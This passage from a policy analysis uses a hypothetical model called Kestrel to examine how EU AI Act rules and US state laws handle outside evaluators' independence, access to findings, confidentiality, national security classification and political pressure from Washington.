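Outside evaluators could have more work under the two regimes, but some of that work may make it harder for them to advise the European Commission. Suppose the EU's scientific panel issues an alert about Kestrel in October 2028, and the Commission looks for an expert to test the model in November. The team that tested Kestrel in February knows it best. But when the Commission judges whether that team is independent, it must consider the team's contracts with Kestrel's developer "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months.

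There is good reason to be cautious about this team, because it might be reluctant to find a danger in November that it missed in February. The case against a firm that had audited only a rival developer in Illinois would be much weaker, but the Commission would have to consider that contract too.

A firm that finished a single job for a developer in February 2028 would be outside the 12-month minimum look-back period by March 2029, though the Commission could look further back. A firm that audited the developer every year would always fall within that period. If Massachusetts required an evaluation every 120 days, even more firms would be in this position.

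Suppose 12 firms could test Kestrel's hacking ability, and nine of them had worked for some developer during the past year. If the Commission rejected all nine, only three would remain, and they might be busy or less experienced. More demand for evaluators should eventually bring in new firms, but many of them would also need developers as clients.

Working for free would not fully solve the problem, because the Commission has to consider unpaid contracts too. An unpaid evaluator will usually still sign a confidentiality agreement to get access to a model.

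Since no past contract automatically disqualifies an expert, the Commission could reasonably treat a confidentiality agreement as a minor concern and a large recent contract with Kestrel's developer as a serious one. It could also publish how it plans to decide such cases. Without that guidance, a firm that hopes to work for the Commission won't know which private jobs to turn down.

Working for the Commission should cause fewer problems with private clients. It would not give a firm a financial interest in a developer under Illinois law, or make the firm dependent on one under the Code. But the firm would have to stay independent throughout its appointment, so it might have to refuse private work until the evaluation ended.

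A similar problem could arise if one firm did both the February tests and the Illinois audit. Illinois law doesn't expressly forbid this. But if the developer had promised thorough outside testing in its framework, the auditing firm would have to judge whether its own tests had been thorough. Using separate firms would cost the developer more but make both reports more credible.

### Who can read the findings

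The AI Office could receive findings that the developer withholds from Illinois officials. If the February evaluators discovered that Kestrel's monitoring missed a third of simulated break-ins, the AI Office would learn this from the model report, which the developer must provide without redactions unless national security laws require them. The developer could remove the finding from the Illinois audit report if publishing it would endanger cybersecurity, and state officials could not obtain the missing passage on request.

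The AI Office could probably ask the developer for the unredacted audit report as well. Illinois law requires the company to keep a copy, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents it needs to check compliance. The Commission would have to protect any trade secrets in the report, so Illinois officials might still not learn what the passage contained.

Developers have reason to worry about how much information they must send abroad. A model report describes the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, which would be valuable to a competitor. EU law requires officials and appointed experts to keep such information confidential.

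However, if the Commission brought a case against a competitor, that competitor's lawyers might read some of it. The competitor's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read any documents from Kestrel's developer in the case file unredacted. They could not show them to their client, and the Commission could withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. Kestrel's developer would also have to identify its business secrets when the Commission asked, or the Commission could treat the documents as containing none.

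Evaluators working under both regimes would need to keep their information separate. If an Illinois auditor found a serious danger in the company's documents, it might want to warn the AI Office but fear a lawsuit for breaking its confidentiality agreement. The auditor may be able to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, but EU protections might not help it much in an American court.

US national security law could leave a larger gap. If the US government classified the results of Kestrel's biological weapons tests, the developer could lawfully withhold them from the AI Office. The Office could ask to run its own tests on Kestrel, but the United States might use export controls to stop foreigners from using the version without safeguards. The developer would then have to disobey one of the two governments or withdraw Kestrel from Europe.

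### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has opposed both state regulation of AI and parts of the EU's approach. Skadden reports that Illinois enacted its law despite the administration's strong opposition to state rules for AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could conflict with an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration also objected to the EU's Code of Practice, and President Trump threatened the EU with serious consequences after it fined Google under a different law.

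Cooley advises companies to keep complying with state laws while they follow federal developments, because those laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. But California's law already has an exception where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract prohibited Kestrel's developer from describing certain tests, California could not require it to describe them.

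Pressure on the EU is more likely to affect how the Commission uses its powers than whether it has them. The Commission decides whether to test a model, open formal proceedings or impose a fine. If it feared American retaliation over Kestrel, it could send more questions instead of demanding access, or accept the developer's promises to improve. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the Commission had given in to pressure, lacked staff or found the developer's answers convincing.

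A delay would not rule out a later fine for Kestrel's developer. If it broke the AI Act in March 2028 and corrected the problem that month, the Commission would have until March 2033 to fine it. New steps in the investigation could extend the deadline to March 2038, and a court case could extend it further. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on Kestrel, the Commission would have to hear that company's views before closing the case, which would make it harder to drop quietly for political reasons.

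The voluntary Code is more exposed to political pressure than the AI Act. If the US government persuaded American developers to leave the Code, they would still have to evaluate their models under the Act, but they would no longer be committed to using outside evaluators. The AI Office would have to argue, case by case, that a company's own tests were not good enough. If Kestrel's developer had also promised outside tests in its public framework for the states, that promise would still bind the developer until it changed the framework.
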